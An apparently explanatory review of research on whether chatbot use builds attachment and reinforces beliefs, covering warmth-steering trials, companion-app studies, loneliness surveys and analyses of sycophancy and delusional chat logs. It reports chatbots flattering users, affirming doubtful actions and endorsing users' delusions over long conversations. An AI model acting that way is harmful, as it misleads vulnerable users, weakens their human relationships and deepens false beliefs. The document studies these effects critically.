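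If the groups' opinions never diverged, or if the differences disappeared within weeks of the switch, supporters of the first view would have to concede that feeds mostly change what people see. A difference that lasted the full six months would be much harder for supporters of the second view to explain. This would be especially true for people who had shown no interest in politics when they joined, because the ranked feed could not have been responding to an existing demand for political posts.

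## Does repeated conversation with a chatbot build attachment?

Almost everyone in the feed experiments had used a ranked feed for years before researchers changed it. Chatbot trials can start closer to a person's first use, because researchers can give people an unfamiliar chatbot. They can also decide how it talks and take it away at the end. Since 2025, several teams have run such trials for between five days and four weeks, while others have surveyed the same users over a year.

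Although the studies' findings look contradictory, most of them can be true at once, because the studies compared different things over different periods. In one trial, people felt closer to a chatbot over a period of days, while in another they felt less understood by it over a period of weeks. Heavy users tend to be lonelier, yet a trial that assigned people to a companion chatbot did not find them lonelier than people who played word games.

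### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

The most detailed trial, by Kirk and colleagues, measured wanting and liking separately. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers as it processes it. The researchers trained an additional list, called a steering vector, for the open model Llama-3.1-70B. Adding the vector to the model's own numbers made its replies warmer, and subtracting it made them colder. The researchers made five versions by adding or subtracting all or half of the vector, or leaving the model unchanged. The settings ran from −1 (coldest) through 0 (the ordinary model) to 1 (warmest). Replies at the warm end included jokes, expressions of emotion, claims of personal experience and signs of interest in the relationship. Replies at the cold end were formal and impersonal.

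A written instruction to be warm would have been simpler, but users can get a chatbot to abandon it. In one test, simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation. Chatbots that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point warmth scale, while strongly steered versions shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

The four-week trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults in spring 2025, and 1,820 finished it. The researchers randomly assigned which version of the chatbot each participant used, whether they discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations. Participants talked with their assigned version for five to ten minutes each weekday. After each conversation, they rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was from 0 to 100. The first two ratings measured liking. To measure wanting,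 the researchers asked participants every Friday how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", a measure they called separation distress.

| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Average lead of the two warm versions over the two cold ones | Change in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 | Fell from 11 to 4 over 20 sessions |
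| How helpful it was | 0.2 (no clear difference) | No clear change |
| Separation distress | 6.0 | Grew slightly |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 | Shrank slightly |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 | Compared only at the end |

The gap in engagingness between the warm and cold chatbots narrowed over the month. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points in total, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4 points. Slightly more than half of the change came from people getting used to the cold chatbots, and the rest came from people tiring of the warm ones. A company that compared the versions after one conversation would see an advantage for warmth nearly three times as large as the one that remained after twenty conversations.

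Separation distress rose by about 2 points a week across all versions of the chatbot, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, so it may reflect the end of the conversations rather than four weeks of growing attachment. On earlier Fridays participants knew they would talk to the chatbot again on Monday, but on the last one they were about to lose it. The ending does not explain why distress rose faster with warmer versions, since everyone faced it, but that difference was small and only just statistically significant.

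Sadness is also an imperfect measure of wanting, because people may be sad to lose a chatbot they merely enjoyed. Asking people how likely they are to seek AI companionship in the future comes closer to measuring a drive to seek more. A month with a warm version raised that stated likelihood, while in a separate study a single conversation had no detectable effect on it a month later.

The researchers also looked for attachment in participants' behaviour. At the end, participants could leave at once or spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. About 44% said goodbye, and they reported much more separation distress than those who left at once (66 points versus 36). But many participants with the coldest version also said goodbye, so the warm and cold versions did not differ overall. Some people may have stayed out of politeness or curiosity.

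### One extra case in 23

Averages can hide people whose liking and wanting move in opposite directions. Kirk and colleagues therefore fitted one trend line to each person's ratings of the chatbot and another to their separation distress, and sorted people by the directions of their two lines.

| | Distress rising | Distress falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rising** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking falling** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

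The researchers regarded the 23% whose distress rose while their liking fell as showing signs of dependency. They estimated that this pattern would appear in one additional person for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. That is a difference of 4.3 percentage points, which would fit a rise from about 21% to about 25%. Most people with this pattern would therefore have shown it with a cold chatbot too. When the researchers compared warm versions discussing personal matters with cold versions discussing policy, they estimated one additional case per 11 people.

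The 23% is not a rate of addiction, because the sorting used only the direction of each line. Someone whose liking fell by one point while their distress rose by one point counts the same as someone with large changes. Distress also jumped in the last week for people in general, so many would be classed as "rising" whatever their chatbot was like. The difference between randomly assigned groups is better evidence than the total, although it also relies on a single question to measure wanting.

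### More warmth is not always more attractive

Attachment and appeal both peaked at the moderately warm setting of 0.5 and fell at the warmest. A dose-response curve describes how an outcome changes with the strength of whatever causes it. Kirk and colleagues fitted curves in which warmth helps at first and then counts against the chatbot. An invented curve with the same general shape is

score relative to the ordinary model = 7w − 4w² − 4w³,

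where w is the warmth setting. From coldest to warmest, the five scores are −7, −4, 0, 2 and −1. The two warm versions beat the two cold ones by 6 points on average, but that average conceals the fall between 0.5 and 1. A trial with only a cold version and a very warm one would have missed the peak.

Kirk and colleagues compare the drop at the highest levels to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. Excessive emotion and claims of personal experience may put people off when they know the speaker is a machine.

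The researchers also scored 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025 for the same relationship-seeking behaviour. Scores rose by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median 2025 model matched a setting of about 0.28. If the curve held for those models, making them somewhat warmer would have increased attachment. But the trial tested only five settings, so its results cannot show precisely where the peak is. The scores used to place commercial chatbots on the trial's scale also came from another language model, GPT-4.1.

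The vector also changed the model's sycophancy. On standard tests, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a somewhat wider range of settings than the trial used. Some of the apparent effect of friendliness may therefore be an effect of agreement. The next section covers a three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots that addresses this more directly.

### No gain in health, and a comparison without randomisation

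After a month, the warm and cold groups did not differ on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, general wellbeing and social ties. For emotional health, the estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of ±0.05, so even a modest average benefit or harm is unlikely. Warm chatbots lifted people's mood a little more than cold ones during each conversation, but this advantage also faded.

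People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The personal conversations could have done harm, or the political ones could have done some good. To find out which, Kirk and colleagues used a second study, in which 1,506 people had a single session with the chatbot and most answered the questionnaires again a month later. People who had talked about politics for a month had better emotional health than this group, while people who had talked about personal matters had about the same. The researchers suggest that the personal conversations took up time that could have been better spent.

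Participants were not randomly assigned to one session or twenty, however. Both groups came from the same recruitment pool, but people willing to commit to a month of daily sessions may differ from those who sign up for one. The same weakness also affects the finding that the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session. The trial did randomise the chatbot's warmth, the topic and the memory, so it provides strong evidence that a chatbot's manner affects attachment, but weaker evidence that repetition does.

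### The first week and the weeks after

Repetition was the main influence in a shorter trial. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked people to seek advice about their relationships from a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days, and analysed data from the 992 who finished. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a control group's chatbot was given no information about its user.

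Closeness to the chatbot averaged 4.2 and rose by 0.15 points per session in all three groups, or about 0.6 points from the first day to the last. The reported effect size, d = 0.19, is also per session. It divides the rise by the variation remaining after accounting for each person's own level and trend, so it is not comparable with an effect size based on differences between people. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness rose similarly. Since everyone used a chatbot and the topic changed each day, the increase could partly reflect the order of the topics or people getting used to the study.

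This rise seems to conflict with the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which people's sense of being connected to and understood by the chatbot fell by 1.7 points a week. But Kirk and colleagues first asked about this on the first Friday, after five conversations, which is when Akbulut and colleagues stopped, so closeness may grow for a few days and then decline. Participants' view of the chatbot as more of a friend or a tool fits this timing, because it differed between versions by that Friday and then barely changed.

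Attachment to a new chatbot develops differently in people who already have an AI companion. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 110 users of Replika and Character.AI, two AI companion apps, to chat once a week for four weeks with a chatbot that had no designed personality. On the attachment scale, participants rated the new chatbot lower than they had earlier rated their own companion, by 0.30 points in the first week, 0.79 in the second, 0.37 in the third and 0.24 in the fourth.

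Hwang and colleagues interpret the narrowing of the gap from the third week as companionship developing quickly. Yet the gap was almost the same in week four as in week one, so attachment mostly dipped and recovered. Participants brought expectations from their own companions, and these strongly predicted how they rated the new chatbot from the start. Only 84 people remained by the fourth week, and if those who disliked the chatbot were the most likely to leave, their leaving would have helped raise the average. Because the study had no comparison group, we cannot tell how much of the recovery came from the conversations.

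### Does it matter that the chatbot remembers?

Giving a chatbot memory of earlier conversations made little difference to attachment in the two trials that tested it. Kirk and colleagues found no effect on liking or psychosocial health, although memory made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend than a tool, by 3 points out of 100. Participants noticed the memory, rating how well the chatbot seemed to remember them at 84 out of 100 with it and 33 without. Even without memory, warm versions seemed more personalised than cold ones, so a friendly manner may already create much of the impression that memory is supposed to give.

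Akbulut and colleagues found that neither memory nor the questionnaire profile changed how close people felt or how fast closeness grew. They also tested over-reliance by asking participants to suggest unusual uses for a household object, with a bonus apparently at stake, while the chatbot proposed some impossible uses. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted no more of the impossible ideas than the control group, but they did accept more of the plausible ones. This may be reasonable trust. It could also be a chance result, because the researchers did not correct for the many other comparisons they ran.

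On the first day, both personalised groups were less inclined than the control group to follow the chatbot's advice. The memory group's chatbot had nothing stored in memory yet, so its instructions to personalise may have caused this. These instructions are part of what each trial tested, and different wording might produce different results. Neither trial lasted long enough to test a memory built up over years, and a user with such a memory would lose more by switching to another chatbot.

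### Compared with what?

To measure the effect of talking to a chatbot at all, a trial needs a comparison group that doesn't talk to one. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play the New York Times word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. With about 78 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only fairly large differences, of roughly 0.45 standard deviations or more.

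After one week and after two, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to than the games group, averaging about 1.9 on a five-point scale compared with 1.5. The difference had gone by day 21. People who began with a stronger wish for company tended to see more human qualities in the chatbot, and those who saw more human qualities said the chatbot had affected their relationships more, usually for the better. But seeing more human qualities was not linked to scores on the social health questionnaire, so the questionnaire did not confirm the benefits these users perceived.

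Four weeks after the trial, the researchers asked participants whether they had carried on. Of the 65 people in each group who replied, 14 (22%) had kept using Replika and 40 (62%) had kept playing the games. Most people assigned to a companion evidently did not form an attachment strong enough to bring them back. Wordle is a demanding comparison, because millions of people already play it daily. The result is also weak evidence about people who choose to seek out a companion, who may be much more receptive.

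Results from other trials also conflict. In a 2021 trial described by Guingrich and Graziano, 118 people had seven short chats with Mitsuku, a chatbot from before large language models, and liked it less over time. In a 2025 trial, people who had daily emotional conversations with modern chatbots for five weeks became more attached to them, but not more dependent. The trials differed in chatbot quality and conversation frequency, and either might explain the opposite results.

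How long researchers track loneliness also matters. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues found that people felt less lonely straight after using an AI companion, consistently over a week. But repeated short-term relief does not necessarily make someone less lonely a month later.

Messaging another person appears to help more than messaging a chatbot. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) assigned 296 first-year university students to two weeks of messaging with a supportive chatbot, messaging with a randomly chosen fellow student, or writing a short journal entry. The chatbot did not produce the same psychological benefits as the other student. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that the chatbot did appear to ease negative mood, and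 that the researchers warn against concluding that chatbots make people lonelier. The result matters more for people who would otherwise be messaging someone than for people who would be alone.

### When people choose how much to use

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and their conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. They detected no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of these, but the results were different for behavior that participants chose themselves.

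Participants could talk for longer than five minutes, and those who did had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Selection would produce this pattern, because differences appeared with how long people chose to talk but not between the randomly assigned conditions. People who trusted the chatbot more and found it more socially attractive also tended to become more dependent on it, which suggests that heavy users differed from light users in other ways.

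The trial does not rule out influence, however. The researchers randomised how people talked and what about, but not for how long, so long conversations might still do harm that a change of voice would not. They also did not include a group without a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano point out that the associations between heavier use and worse outcomes were small, at 0.06 or less on the scale the researchers used.

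### Following people for a year

Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for twelve months to learn whether chatbot use or loneliness came first, and reported the results in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* The answer depended on the measure. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict later connection. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* adds that the study was exploratory and surveyed people four times.

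Researchers often approach such questions with a cross-lagged model, which estimates influence in both directions at once. In its simplest form it has two equations:

later loneliness = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier use

later use = c × earlier use + d × earlier loneliness.

The cross-lagged coefficients are b and d. If b is positive, among people who were equally lonely in January, those who used chatbots more that month were lonelier in July. But b estimates the effect of chatbot use on loneliness only if nothing else connects January's use with July's loneliness.

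A lasting trait can easily provide such a connection. Suppose chatbot use and loneliness have no effect on each other, but some people always have few friends nearby, which makes them both lonelier and keener on chatbots. January's loneliness score is an imperfect measure of this trait, because it also reflects how the person felt that day. January's chatbot use carries extra information about the trait, so it helps predict July's loneliness. The table shows what the model would estimate if the trait accounted for half of the variation in use, with all coefficients in standard deviations.

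| Loneliness measure | Share of its variation due to the trait | Apparent effect of use on later loneliness | Apparent effect of loneliness on later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One noisy question | 25% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A broad, stable scale | 80% | 0.21 | 0.53 |

All four true effects in the invented figures are zero. Yet chatbot use seems to be the stronger cause with the noisy question, and loneliness seems to be the stronger cause with the stable scale. Folk and Dunn found a similar reversal between their two measures. The invented figures show that such a reversal can occur when neither chatbot use nor loneliness affects the other, but they do not show that a trait produced Folk and Dunn's results.

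With three or more surveys, researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each person with their own average. They can ask, for example, whether someone who usually chats for ten minutes a day is lonelier than usual after a month of chatting for thirty. A lasting trait cannot explain that difference, but an event such as a break-up still could. Surveys spaced months apart will also miss a lift in mood that fades overnight or a dependence that takes five years to develop.

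In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had interacted more intensively at the start still did so, and they also used chatbots more for companionship and told them more about themselves. Zhang and colleagues report that sustained engagement predicted lower well-being, mainly because heavier users spent less time with other people.

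But the path from engagement at the start to well-being a year later was close to zero, at −0.03 standard deviations for interaction intensity. The significant link ran through engagement at the second survey, which the researchers measured at the same time as the well-being it was supposed to explain. They also measured time spent with others only at that point. Unhappy people who see few friends may turn to chatbots, which would produce the same correlations. The researchers could not test that possibility because their model had no path from earlier well-being to later engagement.

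These associations are small. Someone whose interaction intensity was one standard deviation higher spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person, and each additional standard deviation of in-person time was associated with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.02 standard deviations of well-being. Dropout may also have biased the results, because 63% of users dropped out, and the most intensive users and those with higher well-being were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for these differences but acknowledge that the adjustment cannot remove bias from traits they did not measure.

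### A trial that could separate the explanations

A decisive trial would randomise how much people talk to a chatbot over a long period, which none of these studies did. It would recruit people who had not used chatbots for company and assign them to a warm companion chatbot, a plain chatbot, messaging with another person, or an activity such as word games. People in the chatbot groups would also be randomly assigned a daily limit, such as ten minutes or an hour. Detecting an average difference of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,600 people per group, ten times the number analysed in the entire Replika trial.

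The trial would need to last about a year, with brief questions about loneliness right after conversations and longer questionnaires every month or two. To test whether chatbots displace human company, researchers would record how much time participants spent with other people before any change in well-being. Participants would lose access on random dates they did not know in advance, some after one month and others after six, so that researchers could distinguish distress at losing the chatbot from attachment that had grown over time.

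Another group would keep free access after the payments stopped. Whether they came back, and whether they still enjoyed the conversations, would be better evidence of wanting without liking than their answers to a question about sadness. If people kept returning to warm companions as their enjoyment fell, but did not do so with plain chatbots, it would be hard to attribute the difference to the kind of person who signs up.

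Even a trial of this size might include few people who would become severely attached, and researchers could not ethically assign someone in crisis to a companion designed to deepen attachment. They could instead randomly offer some existing heavy users help to cut back and leave the rest to carry on as before. If those who cut back became less lonely, heavy use had been contributing to their loneliness. If they stayed just as lonely despite using the chatbot much less, selection would be the likelier explanation.

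## Do agreeable chatbots strengthen users' beliefs over time?

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the vector that made chatbots warmer also made them more sycophantic. Even a slight tendency to agree could matter if each exchange makes the user more certain and the next reply more affirming. No study has followed this whole process in a representative group of users, but several have tested parts of it.

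### From a bias of three points to one of eleven

The clearest demonstration of compounding comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), a series of experiments with 1,401 people that did not involve conversation. In the first, 50 participants saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers, and it then labelled 65% of new sets "more sad".

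The program exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy, with only 63% correct. In the extreme case, the answers are unrelated to the faces, and 53% of them happen to be "more sad". A program that guesses in those proportions matches about 50% of the answers, while one that always guesses "more sad" matches 53%, so training favours the second. When the researchers trained the program on random answers with a three-point tilt towards "more sad", it labelled every set "more sad". When they added the same tilt to otherwise correct answers, its bias stayed at three points.

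Another 50 people then judged 300 sets alongside the biased program. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the program's, and could then change theirs. They did so in 33% of the cases where the two answers differed. Their first answers also drifted, even though they hadn't yet seen the program's answer for that set.

| Who judged the faces | Share called "more sad" (50% is correct) |
|---|---|
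| First group of people | 53% |
| Program trained on their answers | 65% |
| New people, before working with the program | 50% |
| New people, average while working with it | 56% |
| New people, last 50 sets | 61% |

In a comparison without AI, a second group of people replaced the program. They studied the first group's answers and then called 55% of new sets "more sad", which was not significantly more than the first group did. People who saw the second group's answers hardly changed their own, going from 50.6% "more sad" to 51.5%.

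The human answers were less biased than the program's, which alone could explain the difference. Glickman and Sharot therefore misled some participants about the source of the answers. People who saw the program's answers but thought they were a person's reached 55% by the last 50 sets, and so did people who saw human answers but thought they were an AI's. So the drift depended both on the program's larger bias and on people's readiness to learn from what they believed was an AI.

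The experiment went through the feedback loop only once, because the last group's answers were never used to retrain the program. It also did not test whether the bias lasted. Without the program, people tended to correct themselves. The first group called 57% of the sets "more sad" in the first quarter of the task and 52% after that. The same self-correction might have removed the learned bias once the program was gone.

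### Accurate systems correct people in the same way

In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of moving dots were moving to the right. Participants worked in turn with a program that was always correct, one whose answers averaged 25 points too high, and one with large random errors. With the accurate program, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. With the biased one, their average overestimate rose from 0.6 points to 2.7. Participants always answered before seeing the program's estimate, so they must have been learning from earlier rounds rather than copying.

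Both effects grew with practice. In longer follow-ups with 50 people each, the accurate program reduced errors by 3.6 points, and the biased one pushed estimates about 5 points too high. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more, but the researchers found that both had influenced them equally.

Working with AI therefore doesn't have to amplify errors, and a good system can improve its users' own judgement. But the dot task had a correct answer, which the accurate program gave after every round. Someone who asks a chatbot whether they were right to miss their sister's wedding has no such answer to check against, and the chatbot has only their side of the story.

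### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 language models approved of what users had done or planned to do. They reported that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This gap is in percentage points. People approved 39% of the time, so a relative increase of 49% would put the models at about 58%. A table in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint gives the models rates from 77% to 94% on requests for personal advice, with an average of 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate, or 2.2 times as high.

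These rates leave out replies that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved, which made up about 70% of both the human and the chatbot replies. With those replies included, the models explicitly approved in 25% of replies and people in 12%, based on the table's counts. The models still approved about twice as often, but the gap shrinks to 13 points.

The models also judged 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had ruled against the poster, and the models cleared the poster in 51% of them. In one post, someone had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because the park had no bins, and GPT-4o praised their intention to clean up. Because of how the posts were chosen, the human rate of clearing posters was 0%, and any judge who sometimes disagreed with the forum would have looked lenient.

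### One conversation about a conflict

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test the effects of such approval. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a real conflict from their past to a chatbot and discussed it for eight rounds. The chatbot took either their side or the opposite side. On a seven-point scale, people whose chatbot took their side felt 1.04 points more in the right than the others did, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

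The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts. Participants trusted the advice less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

However, the researchers had instructed the second chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The gap could therefore have arisen because affirmation made people surer of themselves, criticism made them less sure, or both. The researchers did not include a neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

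Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) later made that comparison in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, testing 1,099 people after a single conversation about a conflict. People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person in the conflict more than those who talked to a neutral one, and were no worse at considering that person's perspective. This suggests that criticism produced some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found, although blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right.

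### Why agreement pays

Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality, and said they were 13% more likely to return to the chatbot that gave them. The researchers argue that this gives developers little reason to reduce sycophancy. If developers train on users' ratings, this preference also makes later versions more agreeable. Such training probably contributed to the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

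Users may not realise that they are choosing agreement. When participants in the live conversations wrote about the chatbot, 7% of those who used the affirming version called it objective or unbiased, as did 8% of those who used the critical version.

Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots and asked which they would like to continue with. Participants chose the sycophantic one 55% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Each conversation lasted only three rounds, so these results measure first impressions. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, first impressions exaggerated the lasting appeal of a warm chatbot.

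### Three weeks of agreement

The five main studies by Ibrahim and colleagues involved 3,075 people. The longest followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, mostly doubtful decisions such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

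People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the group using the sycophantic chatbot than in the group using the neutral one (d = 0.19). The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its social interactions, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 out of seven (d = 0.20). A d of 0.20 is a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, which would put the average person in the sycophantic group at about the 42nd percentile of the neutral group. Both groups spent as much time with other people.

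A separate experiment with 592 people may help explain the lower satisfaction. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people felt more strongly that they had talked through their problem enough (d = 0.26). They also expected a friend, partner or relative to need more effort to understand them (d = 0.18).

Beliefs showed little sign of hardening over the three weeks. People who used the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than those who used the neutral one, and their certainty did not rise from session to session. The two groups also scored the same on intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one may be wrong. The greater willingness to ask AI for advice appeared early and persisted but did not clearly grow. Only the feeling that the chatbot understood them grew, and it grew faster with the sycophantic version.

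These results are evidence against the idea that every agreeable conversation makes the average user a little more stubborn. They are weaker evidence about how one particular belief changes when someone discusses it repeatedly. Participants picked from 16 topics at each session, so few are likely to have discussed the same belief 12 times, and the chatbot started each session with no record of the last one. The results may therefore not apply to someone who returns every night to the same theory about their neighbours with a chatbot that remembers it.

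### When user and chatbot amplify each other

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) describe how a chatbot's agreement could strengthen a user's suspicion over time. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. In the paper's account, a user voices a suspicion and the chatbot treats it as reasonable. The user becomes more convinced, and the next message reflects this. The chatbot bases its reply partly on that message, and so supports a stronger version of the suspicion.

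The researchers expect the risk to be greatest for people who have trouble checking their beliefs against reality. People with psychosis, for example, often reach confident conclusions from little evidence. Isolated people are also at greater risk because they have fewer friends who might object. Two of the researchers had seen similar patterns in patients at UK clinics.

Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one playing a user with some degree of paranoia and the other playing the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. But the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, and a language model playing a paranoid user may be easier to influence than a real person. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the chatbot adapts to a paranoid user than that a real user would adapt to the chatbot.

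### Nineteen sets of chat logs

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected more than 390,000 messages from real chatbot conversations with 19 people whose chats showed delusional thinking. Many believed that the chatbot was conscious or that they had made a great scientific discovery. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages.

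Many of the same researchers then asked who was influencing whom. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used a language model to label every message as endorsing a delusion or not. They fitted a statistical model in which each endorsement makes later ones more likely, both by the same speaker and by the other. The effect fades with each turn, t, that the affected speaker takes. The amount it adds to the logarithm of the odds is

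β × exp(−λt),

where β sets the strength and λ the speed of fading. For a user's effect on the chatbot, β is 5.68 and λ is 1.51. After one turn the formula gives 1.25, which multiplies the odds of an endorsement by exp(1.25), or about 3.5. The table applies the same calculation to all four average effects.

| Who endorsed the delusion | Whose later messages | Odds multiplied by, after one turn | After three turns |
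|---|---|---|---|
| User | Chatbot | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Chatbot | User | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| User | User | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 2.6 | 1.7 |

Users strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but this effect soon faded. The chatbot's own earlier messages had a more lasting effect on what it wrote later, so its successive endorsements of delusions add up. Based on the average estimates, if the chatbot endorsed a delusion in every message, the chance that its next message would also do so would rise from 7% and level off at about 81%. If the user endorsed a delusion in every message, that alone would raise the chance to only about 28%.

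Most commentators on these cases have blamed sycophancy, the chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever the user has just written. If Mehta and colleagues are right, the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies matters more, and that consistency could keep a delusion going even after the user has begun to doubt it.

The model also fitted the logs much better when it included the chatbot's effect on the user. This counts against the view that the chatbots only echoed their users, but it does not prove that they persuaded anyone. If a user spends an evening planning a faster-than-light engine, the user and the chatbot will send matching messages for hours, even if neither changes the other's mind. That shared topic could look like influence in the statistics. The labels are also imperfect. When the researchers checked a sample, about a third of the user messages that the language model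 had flagged did not qualify according to most human raters.

Mehta and colleagues did not measure whether a chatbot's objections helped. They note that contradicting a delusion often fails in therapy, so the accurate feedback that improved people's estimates of moving dots might do little against delusions.

### What selected cases say about frequency

Moore and colleagues found the 19 people through a support group for people harmed by chatbots, a survey for people who believed a chatbot had harmed them, and journalists. The researchers then excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. Because they selected for delusions, they could not use the sample to estimate how common such episodes are among chatbot users.

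Cases like these can show that chatbots sometimes endorse delusions for thousands of messages, and what those exchanges look like, but not how often this happens or who is most at risk, because the sample includes nobody who began with the same odd idea and dropped it after a day. Without ordinary users' logs for comparison, it is also unclear whether attributing grand significance in 37.5% of messages is unusual for a chatbot. The logs also cannot show what would have happened without a chatbot. Mehta and colleagues point out that radio and television have long supplied the content of delusions without necessarily causing them.

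Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how common mutual amplification is. Estimating this would require a random sample of users, including those who came to no harm, and some measure of their beliefs taken outside the chat.

### Within a conversation and between conversations

Mehta and colleagues measured how agreement builds up within one conversation, which can happen without any stored memory. A new conversation starts without the earlier messages, and half of the conversations in the 19 users' logs had 14 messages or fewer. Delusions that lasted for months must therefore have persisted across many new conversations.

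Stored memory is one way a chatbot's agreement can carry over between conversations. A chatbot that keeps a note describing its user as the discoverer of a new physics may start the next conversation by assuming the note is true. Ibrahim and colleagues cite early evidence that personalisation increases sycophancy, but the chatbot in their own trial had no memory. Kirk and colleagues randomly varied whether the chatbot had memory, but they measured attachment and wellbeing, not whether people became more certain of a belief. None of these studies has tested whether a sycophantic chatbot strengthens a belief more when it remembers earlier conversations.

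Users can also carry context from one conversation to the next themselves. One user whose logs Moore and colleagues studied asked the chatbot to write a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into a series of new conversations, revising it along the way. Most people don't need a saved message, because they remember what the chatbot told them and can repeat it in their first message. Switching off the memory feature would erase the chatbot's record of a false belief, but the user would still believe it.

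## Is heavy use a habit, an addiction or a choice?

The habit view predicts that some heavy users will accept restrictions to use a system less. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this on about 2,000 American adults in *Digital Addiction* (2021). They recorded how long participants spent on their phones, paid some of them to cut down and offered some of them time limits.

One definition of addiction from economics combines habit formation with self-control problems. Habit formation means that use today increases demand tomorrow. A self-control problem means that people use more than they would have chosen in advance. Each can occur without the other. Someone learning the guitar may play more each month because of earlier practice, and be glad of it. Someone who overeats at weddings has a self-control problem, but probably doesn't go to weddings often enough to form a habit.

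### Past use as a stock

The model treats past use as a stock that builds up with use and drains away over time:

S(next) = ρ × (S + x).

Here S is the current stock, x is current use, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share that carries over to the next period. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and someone uses an app for 60 minutes a day. The stock settles at 60, because 0.5 × (60 + 60) = 60. If the person cuts down to 30 minutes, the stock falls to 45 after one period, 37.5 after two and 33.75 after three. A larger stock makes the app more attractive, so the person's earlier, heavier use still adds to the app's appeal for some time after they cut down.

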